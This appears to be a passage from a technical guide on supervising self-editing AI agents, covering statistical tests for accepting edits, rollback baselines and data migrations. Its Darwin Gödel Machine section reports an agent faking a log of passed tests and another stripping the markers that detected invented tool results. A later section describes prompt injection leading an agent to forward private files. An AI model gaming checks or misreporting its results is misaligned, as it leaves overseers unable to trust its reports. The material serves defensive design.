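The requirement gets harder to meet as the agent improves. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks must fix 45% of its failures, and one that fails 5% must fix 95% of them. Eventually, even fixing every failure would not outweigh the allowed loss. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can approve a change only while the agent's average score is below 1 − (1 − *Z*)δ, minus an allowance for measurement error. If every task counts as either a success or a failure, the average score is 1 − *Z*, and the ceiling is 1 / (1 + δ). For δ = 0.05,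 the ceiling is a success rate of 95.2%, or about 90.5% with a measurement error of 0.05.

The rule creates this ceiling by subtracting the full δ even for an edit that broke nothing. Cai and colleagues offer an alternative that subtracts only the losses measured for each edit. An agent above 95% could then accept an edit that fixes a few failures and breaks nothing. But proving such small gains takes more test runs. Under any testing procedure, the worst-case number of runs grows at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement.

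Measuring the change on tasks that already worked is also difficult, because results vary between runs. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time, two single runs of the same unchanged agent will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A comparison based on single runs would measure this as a change of 0.18 and reject an agent that had not changed. With three runs on each side, the average difference is still 0.15. An owner who sets δ at 0.05 therefore needs many runs of every task.

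On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues required λ to be at least 0.05 and allowed δ to be as high as 0.50. With a δ that loose, the formula guarantees an improvement only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks. Even so, the validation step, which used 48 tasks per test, accepted only 2 of 288 proposed edits. Further testing suggested that between 26% and 39% of the proposed edits met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. One rejected edit raised the overall success rate by at least 5.6 percentage points, but the first test had been too small to prove it.

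### What the evidence costs

How many tasks does it take to tell an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time? For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power), the standard formula for the number of tasks per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.75, this gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 tasks per version. The table gives the number for other drops from 80%, and the time a new version would need to collect that many tasks if its owner gives it 20 a day.

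| New success rate | Tasks per version | Time at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25,600 | 3.5 years |
| 77% | 2,940 | 5 months |
| 75% | 1,090 | 55 days |
| 70% | 290 | 15 days |
| 60% | 80 | 4 days |

If Anthropic's 3% drop meant a fall from 80% to 77%, a single owner would need five months of ordinary use to confirm it. A supervisor that looks only for drops can use a one-sided test, which reduces the 1,090 tasks to about 860. Even on a benchmark of 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found that unchanged agents' scores differed by up to 6 percentage points between runs.

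Test tasks are faster than waiting, but they cost money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 1,090 tasks on each of two versions would cost roughly $11,000 to $33,000. Simple tasks are far cheaper. The paper's 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, and at that rate the same comparison would cost about $65.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends running both versions on the same tasks. This reduces the number of tasks needed, because neither version can get a harder set by chance. The fewer results that change between versions, the fewer tasks are needed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's typical edit changed the result on 13 of 58 tasks, or 22%. At that rate, detecting a drop of five percentage points takes about 690 tasks, each run on both versions. If only 7% of results change, about 220 tasks are enough.

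*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate on this idea. The gate ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail, and counts wins (only the new version succeeds) and losses (only the old one does). If the versions were equally good, each counted task would be equally likely to be a win or a loss. Eight wins and no losses would then happen once in 256 times, so that result is decent evidence of an improvement. Five wins and three losses, or better, would happen 36% of the time, so the gate keeps the old version.

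The usual alternative to this gate is to keep any edit that raises the average score. Across five benchmarks and four open models, that practice broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already do. SAGE never broke more than 5.1%, and its final scores were 8.7 points higher on average. However, SAGE reuses the same test tasks for every edit, so edits that pass by luck can still accumulate over a long run.

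*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports that when no real improvement was available, small-model agents that tested repeatedly and kept every apparent gain adopted 13 to 21 useless edits per run. PACE instead treats each edit as a bet. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which eight straight wins would achieve. A version that is no better than the old one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however often the supervisor checks the results. This limit applies to each edit separately, so on average up to five in every hundred useless edits could still be accepted.

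Both gates keep the old version unless the new one is shown to be better. That suits a self-editing agent, which usually has a working version to keep, but it would also block a necessary edit that improves no score, such as a security fix. The agent should also be tested on tasks it never sees while writing edits. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a night when an agent's own small tests showed a gain that did not hold up in a run on 256 reserved tasks.

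An owner who can't run hundreds of tasks after each edit can still catch the worst damage by choosing a job that the agent normally completes 95% of the time and running it five times. A healthy agent will fail two or more of the five runs only 2.3% of the time, while one whose success rate has dropped to 50% will do so 81% of the time. Checking ten important jobs this way takes 50 runs and has about a 20% chance of raising at least one false alarm, so the supervisor should repeat a failed check before it rejects the edit. These checks will rarely detect a drop from 95% to 90%.

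### Gradual release

A company with many users can collect its evidence from real work by starting with a canary deployment and widening it in stages if nothing looks wrong. Suppose 10,000 people each give their agent 20 tasks a day. If 1% of them get the new version, it will handle 1,090 tasks in about 13 hours, and a bad version will reach only 100 people. In practice, the company would need somewhat more tasks, because one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. For any change that might make Claude Code less capable, Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which the change waits at one stage before going further.

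Gradual release works only if the company measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in offline evaluations, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update.

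The release began on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. A larger trial would probably have led OpenAI to the same mistake and made it more confident, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. An owner who judges a personal agent by how pleasant its messages are could make the same mistake.

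A personal agent has only one owner, so it cannot use gradual release. Waiting 55 days for enough ordinary tasks is also impractical, because the agent would have to stop editing itself during that time. The best substitute is a private collection of past tasks with results that the owner accepted. The supervisor can run both versions on these tasks. The owner's corrections are especially useful, because each one records a task and what was wrong with the agent's answer.

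### Agents that get worse as they optimize themselves

Continued self-improvement can make an agent worse. Cagan, Fard and colleagues studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026). They used Pythia, a system that rewrites its own prompts. The prompt tells a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, how to decide whether a doctor's note records a given symptom. Pythia tries the prompt on 200 development notes, analyzes the errors and writes a new version. The researchers ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms and tested the results on 200 other notes.

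They scored each prompt by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged notes that are true cases. A perfect score is 1. All three scores were lower after the seventh round than after the first:

| Symptom | Share of notes with it | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 | Best F1 with a guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
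| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Detection of brain fog was the most erratic. Pythia would tighten the prompt to avoid false alarms, start missing real cases, then loosen it too far. The share of real cases it found swung between all and none. In the two rounds when it found none, at least 95% of its answers were still correct, because so few notes mentioned brain fog.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent, which told Pythia to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. The resulting prompt for brain fog had an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes and 0 on the others, so it had overfitted to the development notes. The second remedy was a selector, which picked the prompt with the best development score after all seven rounds. It chose the round 1 prompt for every symptom.

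Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) concludes that it is better to let such a process run and then choose the best result than to try to steer it. The evidence is thin. Only about six of the 200 test notes recorded brain fog, so finding or missing one of them changes the share of cases found by about 17 percentage points. For the other two symptoms, the guided prompts did better than the unguided ones from round 7, although the table gives the guiding agent's best result, which overstates its performance. The selector was also unreliable. On brain fog, it chose a prompt that scored 0.25 on the test notes, when the prompt from round 2 would have scored 0.44. The study does support keeping every version and not assuming that the latest is the best.

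A supervisor should score rare but important tasks separately. If 3% of an owner's emails are urgent, an agent that never marks an email as urgent is right 97% of the time. A random test set of 1,000 emails would contain only about 30 urgent ones, so a set of 100 emails that the owner has marked as urgent would better test whether the agent still finds them.

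## Choosing which version to go back to

When a supervisor decides that an agent's current version is bad, it has to pick an earlier one to start. It usually picks the last known good version, the most recent one recorded as having worked, but that record is only as reliable as the test behind it. Suppose an edit on Monday makes an agent ignore emails from one customer, and an unrelated edit on Tuesday makes it crash. If the test only checks that the agent starts and answers a probe, the supervisor goes back to Monday's version and the customer still gets no reply. The supervisor would go back to Sunday's version if the test required the agent to pass fifty stored tasks, including one of that customer's emails.

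### When Windows counted a start as good

Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system of the 1990s, could start from either of two saved configurations, each recording which drivers and services to load and how to set up the hardware. *Troubleshooting by Using the Last Known Good Configuration* explains that Windows saved one at shutdown and the other, called Last Known Good, when a user logged on. If a new driver made the computer hang, the user could restart and choose Last Known Good from a menu to load a configuration with no reference to that driver. Windows also switched to Last Known Good automatically when a critical service failed to start.

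By default, Windows treated a start as successful once the first user had logged on, according to Microsoft's *Automatically Starting Services*. It then copied the current configuration over the old Last Known Good configuration. A logon is a fair test of whether a computer starts, because the user needs a working disk, keyboard and screen, but it doesn't test anything that happens afterwards. If a new driver crashed the computer ten minutes after the logon, the saved configuration already included that driver, and there was no older copy.

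Microsoft's example is a video driver that sets a resolution the hardware can't display. Windows starts, but the screen is unreadable. The guide tells the user not to log on, even if that means switching the computer off, because logging on would save the bad driver as good.

Last Known Good also covered very little. It didn't include user profiles or file permissions, and it didn't help if somebody had copied a new driver over the old one, presumably because the configuration listed drivers without storing their files. An agent's version record has the same gap if it lists a skill only by name and the agent later edits that skill's file.

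The opposite mismatch occurs when a version's label changes but its behavior doesn't. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that improves its agents as they work. The system rolled back version 1.0.3 of one agent because the intended prompt change had not taken effect correctly. Evaluating the new prompt's text would have missed this, since the running agent may not have been using that text. A supervisor should therefore record a hash of what the agent loaded, together with the test it passed.

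Administrators could replace the logon with a stricter test. *Creating a Custom Startup Verification Program* suggests counting a database server as started only after it answers a query correctly. If the answer is wrong, the test program can make Windows restart from Last Known Good, or let the computer keep running without saving the current configuration as good.

Running an unproven configuration without saving it as good would work well for agents. OpenClaw saves its trusted settings after every successful start, which is close to Windows' default rule. A supervisor could instead start using a new version after a short trial but keep an older one as the fallback until the new one passes a longer test. MOSS's separate record of the last known good image would be a good place to store which version is the fallback.

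### Keeping many versions and choosing a baseline

Some Linux systems keep many earlier versions. The package manager Nix stores each version of a program in its own location and never overwrites an old one. A numbered "generation" is a set of links to particular versions. To upgrade, Nix builds a new generation, say 43, and then redirects a single link from generation 42 to 43. The redirect either happens completely or not at all, so a power cut can't leave a mixture of the two. The user can later redirect the link to any generation that still exists. NixOS, a Linux distribution built on Nix, also lists earlier generations in its boot menu, as the NixOS Wiki explains, so the user can choose one even if the newest doesn't start.

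Nix doesn't record which generations worked. According to Debian's *nix-env --rollback*, the rollback command selects the highest-numbered generation below the current one. In *Rolling back a channel*, a NixOS user who had just needed a second rollback objected that the previous generation might be broken too. The user recommended starting a generation believed to work and making it the default only after checking that it does. A supervisor should likewise give an agent's old version a trial start, because its surroundings may have changed since it last ran.

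OSTree, which installs and updates complete Linux systems, normally keeps only the current version and the one before it. Project Atomic's *pinning deployments ostree based systems* (2018) introduces a command that protects a chosen version from deletion. Its example pins both versions already on the computer before upgrading from Fedora 27 to Fedora 28, so all three are available afterward. OSTree's *Deployments* explains that extra versions take up little space because they share unchanged files. Each version also has its own system settings, so going back to a version restores its settings along with its code, but not the data in one folder that all versions share.

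*AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends something like pinning for AI agents. A team designates one version as its behavioral baseline, and a rollback restores that baseline instead of the previous version, which may have been released only an hour ago and never proved stable. A version includes the agent's prompts, its tool permissions and the limits on what it may decide alone. AWS also recommends restoring the baseline in under five minutes and rehearsing the procedure every quarter.

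AWS offers this as good practice and cites no measurements, but the argument for a baseline is strong when edits are frequent. Suppose 2% of accepted edits contain a fault nobody has noticed. A single edit is probably fine, but a run of 47 edits has a 61% chance of containing at least one hidden fault (1 − 0.98⁴⁷). A supervisor that goes back only one version keeps nearly all of those faults.

Returning to a baseline also discards every good edit made since, so the supervisor has to choose a newer baseline from time to time. Each replacement can let a small decline through. If a new baseline may score up to two points below the old one on some important ability, ten replacements can lower that score by 20 points without failing a check. Lonkar therefore compares an agent's important abilities with those of a fixed reference version, even when the test for improvement uses the current version.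 Replacing the reference requires a direct comparison between the old and new ones, and the permitted losses are added up over the whole series of replacements.

### Hope's 1,085 self-edits

Versions can accumulate quickly, as they do with the agent Hope. Hope runs on Ouroboros, a system by Razzhigaev and colleagues, and can edit a repository that contains its main loop, tools, prompts, memory code and the logic that reviews its edits. The launcher and supervisor, which start and stop the agent, are outside that repository.

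Hope changes itself through commits, which are saved sets of changes in the version-control system Git. Each commit gets a new version number and goes through four steps:

1. Fixed checks look at the version number, the size of the change and whether it crosses a data boundary.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposed change.
3. Several language models review the change. If too few of them respond, the result can't count as a pass.
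4. The system computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if anything changed during the review.

Restoring an earlier reviewed version doesn't require another review, so recovery is faster and doesn't depend on reviewers that may themselves be broken. Hope's deep reviews of its own code kept aborting because the material for review had outgrown the model's input limit, though the cause appeared to be that the model was unavailable. A rollback that had to pass such a review could also have been stuck.

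By August 6, 2026, Hope had been running for 161 days. It had handled 222,474 public messages, dealt with about 3,600 people and spent $110,600 on models. Its code had 1,085 commits, and Hope had written 94.2% of them. Reviewers had considered 1,522 attempted self-edits, and their recent block rate was 63.5%.

If every commit passed review, 1,085 of the 1,522 attempts succeeded and the overall block rate was about 29%, so the recent block rate can't be typical of the whole period. Either the reviews have become much stricter or some commits didn't go through them. A blocked edit isn't necessarily harmful, since the agent may fix a small problem and resubmit the edit. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewing models can have the same blind spots as the agent.

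Reviewed commits protect only what the agent has committed. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that nearly all the files in a working folder were deleted while it still held uncommitted changes. Going back to an earlier version could not have restored those changes, because no version contained them. The deletion triggered an existing rescue mechanism before the operator reset the system, but they don't explain what caused the deletion or how much the mechanism saved. An agent's supervisor could protect uncommitted changes by copying the working folder every few minutes during an edit.

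An automatic rescue can also restore something the operator wants gone, much as an OpenClaw session once restored its own bad settings. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that the agent may change its own rescue code, but the supervisor must always be able to stop, replace or roll back the agent. They report no case of Hope resisting a shutdown.

Hope is a single deployment, and its makers wrote the report. It is good evidence that an agent can rewrite itself for months under this arrangement and keep working, but it doesn't show how much the arrangement contributed, because there was no comparison without it and the published figures don't include the number of rollbacks.

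### How far back a fault can lie

Hope's 1,085 commits in 161 days average 6.7 a day, so a version was current for about three and a half hours on average. The table shows how many edits accumulate before someone notices a fault, and how many tests are needed to find the edit that caused it.

| Fault noticed after | Edits since then | Tests to find the faulty edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 3 |
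| 1 week | 47 | 6 |
| 1 month | 202 | 8 |
| 161 days | 1,085 | 11 |

Two slots are too few for such an agent. After a week, both contain the fault, and the last version without it is 47 versions back. AWS's quarterly rehearsal is also too infrequent, since the agent would make about 600 edits between rehearsals. Weekly rehearsals would be more sensible.

Keeping more versions takes little storage. Hope has 175,755 lines of code, or roughly 7 MB at 40 characters a line, so even 1,085 full copies of the code would take under 8 GB. Libraries take more space, but versions that use the same libraries can share them. A supervisor could keep every startable version from the past two weeks and one per week from before then, which would be about 115 versions for Hope. It should keep the text of every edit, whichever versions it keeps.

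The number of tests in the table is small because each test rules out about half of the remaining edits. Git automates this search with its `bisect` command. The operator names one version that works and one that doesn't, and Git selects a version about halfway between them. If that version works, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault came in that version or an earlier one. With 47 candidate edits, the largest number that can remain after each test is 24, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1.

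Binary search works only if every test result is correct, because one wrong result permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 90% of the time, a search that needs six tests gets all of them right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 84%. Running each one five times raises it to 95% but takes 30 runs.

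Halving is good at finding a crash or a broken tool, because a test can reproduce the fault every time. It is nearly useless for a small decline in quality, because detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 tasks per version, so six tests would take over 6,500. Halving also assumes that a single edit caused the fault. If an agent's rules have gradually filled up its input, the search will identify whichever rule pushed the input over the limit, even though that rule is no worse than the others.

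The supervisor shouldn't keep the owner waiting while it looks for the best version to restore. It can restore the baseline first, then test the versions between the baseline and the failed update on an isolated copy. The agent should also keep a record of the failed edit, or it may repeat the edit when it meets the same problem again. Exo, the system by Krentsel and colleagues, can restore old code while keeping the full history of events, so the agent still has evidence of what it tried.

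### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps old versions as starting points for new ones, whereas a service keeps them as fallbacks. Zhang and colleagues began with one coding agent and made 80 attempts to produce a better one. For each attempt, the system chooses a parent from its archive of agents. It favors agents that score well and have few working descendants, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. The parent reads the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.

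The new agent then gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent gets another 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the best two so far. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, including those that score worse than their parents.

A broken descendant uses up one of this system's 80 attempts, but the next attempt can still start from the parent. Descendants that score below their parents can still be useful. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, from attempts 4 and 56, because they scored lower than their parents.

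A live service can't explore weaker agents in the hope of a better descendant, as the search does, because the owner would have to work with those agents in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues didn't deploy their agents, so nobody had to rely on the weaker ones, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. An agent could combine the two approaches by developing new versions in an archive outside the service and having the supervisor install only those that pass its tests.

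The highest score in the archive is partly luck, so the supervisor should retest the version that earned it on new tasks before making that version the baseline. If each of 20 versions would solve half of all tasks in the long run, and each is tested once on 60 tasks, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 62% on average.

A version's score can also be false. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that an agent wrote a fake log of passing tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's input, and the agent later treated the tests as passed. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for not inventing tool results, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results. The record of which versions are good must therefore come from tests that the agent can't run, edit or report on by itself.

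A version's quality also depends on the model it uses. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the SWE-bench run, then tested the original agent and the best one with other models:

| Model | Original agent | Best agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |

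The best agent stayed ahead with every model, but its lead varied fourfold. If a provider retires a model, the supervisor should retest the saved versions of the agent with the replacement, because their old scores no longer show how well they work.

### Old versions with known security holes

Going back to an old version also brings back every security hole that later versions fixed. An attacker could exploit this by forcing a device back to a version with a known weakness. Android's Verified Boot, which checks a phone's software before starting it, prevents this with a number called the rollback index. The maker includes the number in each version's signed data and raises it when fixing a security flaw. The phone keeps the lowest number it will accept in storage that reveals tampering, and it won't start a version with a lower one. Google made this protection mandatory for phones launching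 with Android Pie, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*.

Suppose the old version in slot A has index 42, the new one in slot B has 43, and the stored minimum is 42. If the phone raised the minimum to 43 when it first tried to start B, and B then crashed, it could not start A either and would have no working version. Android's instructions therefore allow the phone to raise the minimum only when it starts from a slot already marked successful. The bootloader can do this at the first restart after B is marked successful.

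From then on, slot A is still in storage but no longer works as a fallback. For systems that let users return to an older version, the instructions suggest setting the minimum to the highest value that still lets every bootable slot start, which is 42 here. Slot A then still works as a fallback, but the security hole remains.

The phone's owner can remove the restriction by unlocking the device. Unlocking requires someone to be physically present and erases the owner's data, so a thief can't use a weakness in an old version to read it.

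A typical security hole in an AI agent is a weakness to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Suppose an agent edits itself as often as Hope does, and was forwarding private files in response to such emails until three days ago, when its owner installed a patch that blocks it from sending files to new addresses without approval. Today, the owner notices an unrelated fault that is a week old. The fault appeared 47 versions ago and the patch 20 versions ago, so every version without the fault has the security hole.

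The supervisor needs a version that has neither. It can make one by adding the patch to the old baseline, but the result is a new version and needs its own trial. It is better to do this as soon as the patch exists, while nothing is broken. A sensible order would be:

1. Confirm the patched version in a trial start.
2. Add the patch to the baseline, test the result and pin it as the new baseline.
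3. Raise the minimum, so that the supervisor refuses all unpatched versions.

If attackers are already using the security hole, the supervisor should raise the minimum allowed version at once, even though the agent may be down for a while, because a day offline does less harm than sending private files to strangers. If an unpatched version has to run in an emergency, it should run without access to email or the web.

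The minimum should refer to a separate security level that rises only with security patches, as Android's index does. A minimum based on ordinary version numbers would rule out older versions even when they are safe. The supervisor or the owner must assign the level, rather than the agent. A phone can accept the number in a new version because the manufacturer signed it, but an agent that writes its own versions could label an unpatched one as safe, by mistake or because of an injected instruction. The agent could also set the minimum so high that no saved version would start.

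The supervisor can verify the level by sending stored attack emails to each version it might go back to. A patch in code either blocks the forbidden action or doesn't, so a few attempts show fairly clearly whether it works. A patch that only adds a warning to the prompt is harder to verify, because the model may follow the warning only most of the time. Even if 20 attacks in a row fail, the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

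Hope's rule is that restoring a reviewed version needs no new review, but this can bring back a security hole that nobody knew about when the reviewers approved that version. A supervisor can skip the review during a rollback and still check the security level, because the check only compares two numbers, which takes no model call and almost no time.

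## Data that the new version has already changed

Suppose version 1 of an agent stores each memory as a line of text. Version 2 needs separate fields for the subject, date and source, so when it first starts, it converts the whole memory database to a new format, a step called a migration. Two hours later, version 2 begins to crash. The supervisor puts version 1 back, but version 1 can't read the converted database, so the agent still doesn't work. Restoring last night's copy of the database would get the agent running again, but it would lose everything it had learned since then.

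Every OpenClaw release through 2026.7.1 used the same database formats. Release 2026.7.2 converts the databases to newer formats the first time it starts, and older versions will not run after that. OpenClaw's *Database schemas* once described an unsupported way to return to an older version, in which the operator deleted every table and column that the newer formats had added and lowered the format number stored in the database. In its example, this discarded message deliveries that were still in progress. OpenClaw's *Integrity, troubleshooting, and recovery* now tells operators never to do this and to restore a backup made before the update instead.

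An old version that starts on data it misinterprets can do more harm than one that refuses to start. OpenClaw's *Versioning contract* gives an example in which the tables didn't change. The new version recorded whose restrictions applied to an interrupted task. An older version would ignore that record and could resume the task with the system's own authority. OpenClaw raised the format number just to keep older versions from opening the database.

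### Android's checkpoint for user data

Phones have the same problem with the owner's data, which both slots share. Android doesn't support running an old system on data that a newer one has changed, as Rosenberg and Lawrence explained in *Userdata FS Checkpointing* (2018).

Android 10 therefore introduced a user-data checkpoint, which keeps the old data recoverable during the trial start. As the Android Open Source Project describes it, the process has four steps:

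1. When the phone starts from a slot that isn't yet marked successful, it sets a checkpoint before any program can write to the owner's data.
2. The new version starts and changes the data as it needs to. On phones with the F2FS file system, the file system itself can return to the checkpoint. On others, an extra layer copies the old contents of each block into free space before allowing a program to overwrite them.
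3. If the start fails, the phone restarts and returns to the checkpoint, dropping every change made since.
4. If the start succeeds, the phone commits the checkpoint, which makes the changes permanent.

The phone commits before it saves any new pictures, videos or text messages, so the owner loses none of them if the trial fails. It also keeps old encryption keys until it commits, because the checkpoint doesn't cover the keys and the restored data might be unreadable without them.

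In the Android Open Source Project's code (2018), the commit routine marks the slot successful before it makes the data permanent. This order is safer because a power failure between the two steps at worst leaves the new system with old data, which it can convert again. The opposite order could leave the old system with converted data.

The checkpoint needs free storage, and the code checks every second that at least 100 MiB remain. If less remains, the phone by default commits early and can no longer go back. Since committing also marks the slot successful, a nearly full phone can confirm a version that hasn't finished its trial. Manufacturers can set the phone to restart and discard the changes instead. An agent's supervisor should avoid this choice by checking for enough space before it starts the update. The owner may notice several restarts after a failed update.

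One of the developers explained the design in a message on the Linux kernel mailing list (2018). Phones have no spare partition big enough for a separate snapshot, and the developers expected 99% of updates to succeed. They therefore had the update change the data in place, so that only a rollback would require much extra work. But agents' self-edits fail far more often than 1% of the time, and their databases are usually small enough to copy. It makes more sense for the supervisor to convert a copy and leave the original alone until it confirms the new version.

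The supervisor can also follow Android's timing and hold incoming messages and scheduled jobs in a queue outside the agent during the trial. A rollback would then lose no messages, and with a 90-second trial like MOSS's, the owner would wait at most 90 seconds longer for an answer. However, neither the queue nor Android's checkpoint helps with a fault that appears after confirmation, as the Pixel storage fault in Android 14 probably did.

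### How OpenClaw's updater decides

OpenClaw's documentation from October 2026 gives unusually detailed rules for when an agent may return to its previous version. According to OpenClaw's *How an update runs*, the updater first tests the conversion by copying the databases, settings and plugins to a temporary folder, converting the data there and starting the new version on it, with chat channels and scheduled jobs turned off. The new version has five minutes to report that it is ready. Meanwhile, the old gateway keeps serving users, so a failure at this stage causes no downtime.

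Unlike MOSS's trials, this rehearsal uses the owner's real data, but it makes no model calls, so it could miss a mistake like feralghost's.

If the rehearsal succeeds, the updater stops the old gateway, sets its package aside and installs the new one. A program called Doctor then converts the real data. If the new version fails after that, the updater looks at three things before it goes back:

- **Database formats.** The format number of each existing database must be the same as before the update. The old package must also be able to read any database that the new version created.
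- **Settings.** The updater restores the old settings file only if the current file still matches the hash that Doctor reported after changing it. If the owner has edited the file since, restoring it would erase that edit.
- **Database snapshots.** The updater restores the snapshots it took before the conversion only if the gateway was stopped at the time, the new version has never started, and nothing has written to the databases since.

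If it can't go back safely, the updater leaves the converted data alone and reports `state-migrated-no-rollback`.

An update can fail without changing any database format, for example because its new gateway never reports that it is ready. If the format numbers match and nobody has touched the settings, the updater stops the new version, restores the old package and settings, and starts the old gateway. It checks the restored gateway's version, plugins and channels before recording a rollback. It leaves the databases as they are, so anything written during the update survives.

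An update may also change a data format and then fail before the new version first starts. If Doctor stops before writing anything, the updater can restore the old package as usual. But if Doctor has converted a database, the updater doesn't roll back automatically, even though no user has had a chance to add anything. According to OpenClaw, the updater can't distinguish Doctor's writes from those of another program that opened the database at the same moment. The updater keeps the snapshots, and an operator can restore them by hand. This loses no data if nothing else wrote to the databases, but the agent may be down until the operator restores them. The settings file doesn't have this problem because Doctor reports a hash of what it wrote. A similar record for databases might allow more automatic rollbacks.

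In the third update, the new version converts the data, passes its checks and serves users for two hours before anyone notices a serious fault. The updater doesn't restore the old databases because they lack the messages and memories from those two hours. For an agent as busy as Hope, which handled nearly 1,400 public messages a day, that would be about 115 messages. The updater also deletes the snapshots it could have restored once the new version has passed its checks. The operator can repair the new version or restore a full backup from before the update, which the updater doesn't make automatically.

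Restoring a backup doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. If the agent paid an invoice at ten o'clock and the operator restores a copy from nine, the agent has no memory of the payment and may pay again. The supervisor should keep its own record of payments, sent messages and other outside actions, and give that record to the restored agent before letting it act.

Refusing seems right in the third case, since a program shouldn't decide which two hours an agent forgets. It also means that an owner without a backup can only repair the new version.

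### Why the parts must come from the same backup

OpenClaw advises operators to restore the package, settings, databases, workspaces and credentials as one set. Each agent's own database holds its login details for language models, while a database shared by all the agents holds other records. If the operator restores one database from Monday and keeps the other from Wednesday, their records of which agents, sessions and logins exist may conflict, and the combination can fail even if both files are undamaged.

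Even a copy of a single database can be incomplete. OpenClaw uses the database program SQLite, which often writes recent changes to a second file before merging them into the main one. Copying only the main file while the agent is running can therefore miss data that the agent has already saved. OpenClaw's backup command includes both files.

Credentials also change between a backup and its restoration. One OpenClaw migration moves the logins of phones and other client devices out of the shared database into a separate file. If that update fails, the updater restores the old login tables, and any device that registered after the backup has to register again, which is inconvenient but safe. Restoring access that the owner has revoked is worse. If an owner blocks a stolen phone on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Wednesday, the backup still lists the phone as trusted. The supervisor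 should keep a separate list of revoked credentials and apply it after every restoration.

He and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, build that rule into a design called the Continuity Kernel. It treats a restoration as a new version of the state instead of a return to an old one. If *X*ₖ is the saved state, *X*₍c₎ the current one, and μ a conversion to the format now in use, the restored state is

*X*′ = Restore(*X*₍c₎, μ(*X*ₖ)).

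The operator chooses which parts to restore from the saved state, and everything else stays current. Permissions and revocations always stay current. In the example, the agent would get Monday's memory back and the stolen phone would stay blocked.

This is more flexible than restoring a complete set, but it needs a conversion in the right direction and a reliable record of which parts depend on each other. OpenClaw's migrations only run forward, so its whole-set rule is safer for its users. He and Yu checked their protocol by exploring 2.8 million states of a simplified model and found no violations, but they have not tested it against crashes of a real storage system.

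### An updater is always one version behind

The program that installs an update belongs to the version already running. A fix for a bug in the updater therefore arrives in a package that the faulty updater has to install, so it can help only with later updates. For example, OpenClaw's 2026.9.4 updater can reject a valid package before any code in that package runs, and the operator then has to install it by hand. Android's update engine has the same limitation because, according to the Android Open Source Project, it has only the features and permissions of the current slot.

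A new version can sometimes be designed to work with an old updater. The updater in OpenClaw 2026.9.2 rereads its update records after the new version has converted the database that holds them, and it would fail at the last step if it found a higher format number in the database. Later versions therefore convert the contents immediately but wait to raise the published format number until at least five minutes after the old updater finishes. If the updater seems to have stopped partway through, they wait more than 30 minutes after its last sign of activity.

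Splitting a risky change into two updates is simpler. The agent first installs an updater that can save and restore the new kind of data. It installs the version that converts the data only after confirming the first update. OpenClaw used an earlier release in this way to prepare for moving its device logins.

### An overwritten file and an interrupted conversion

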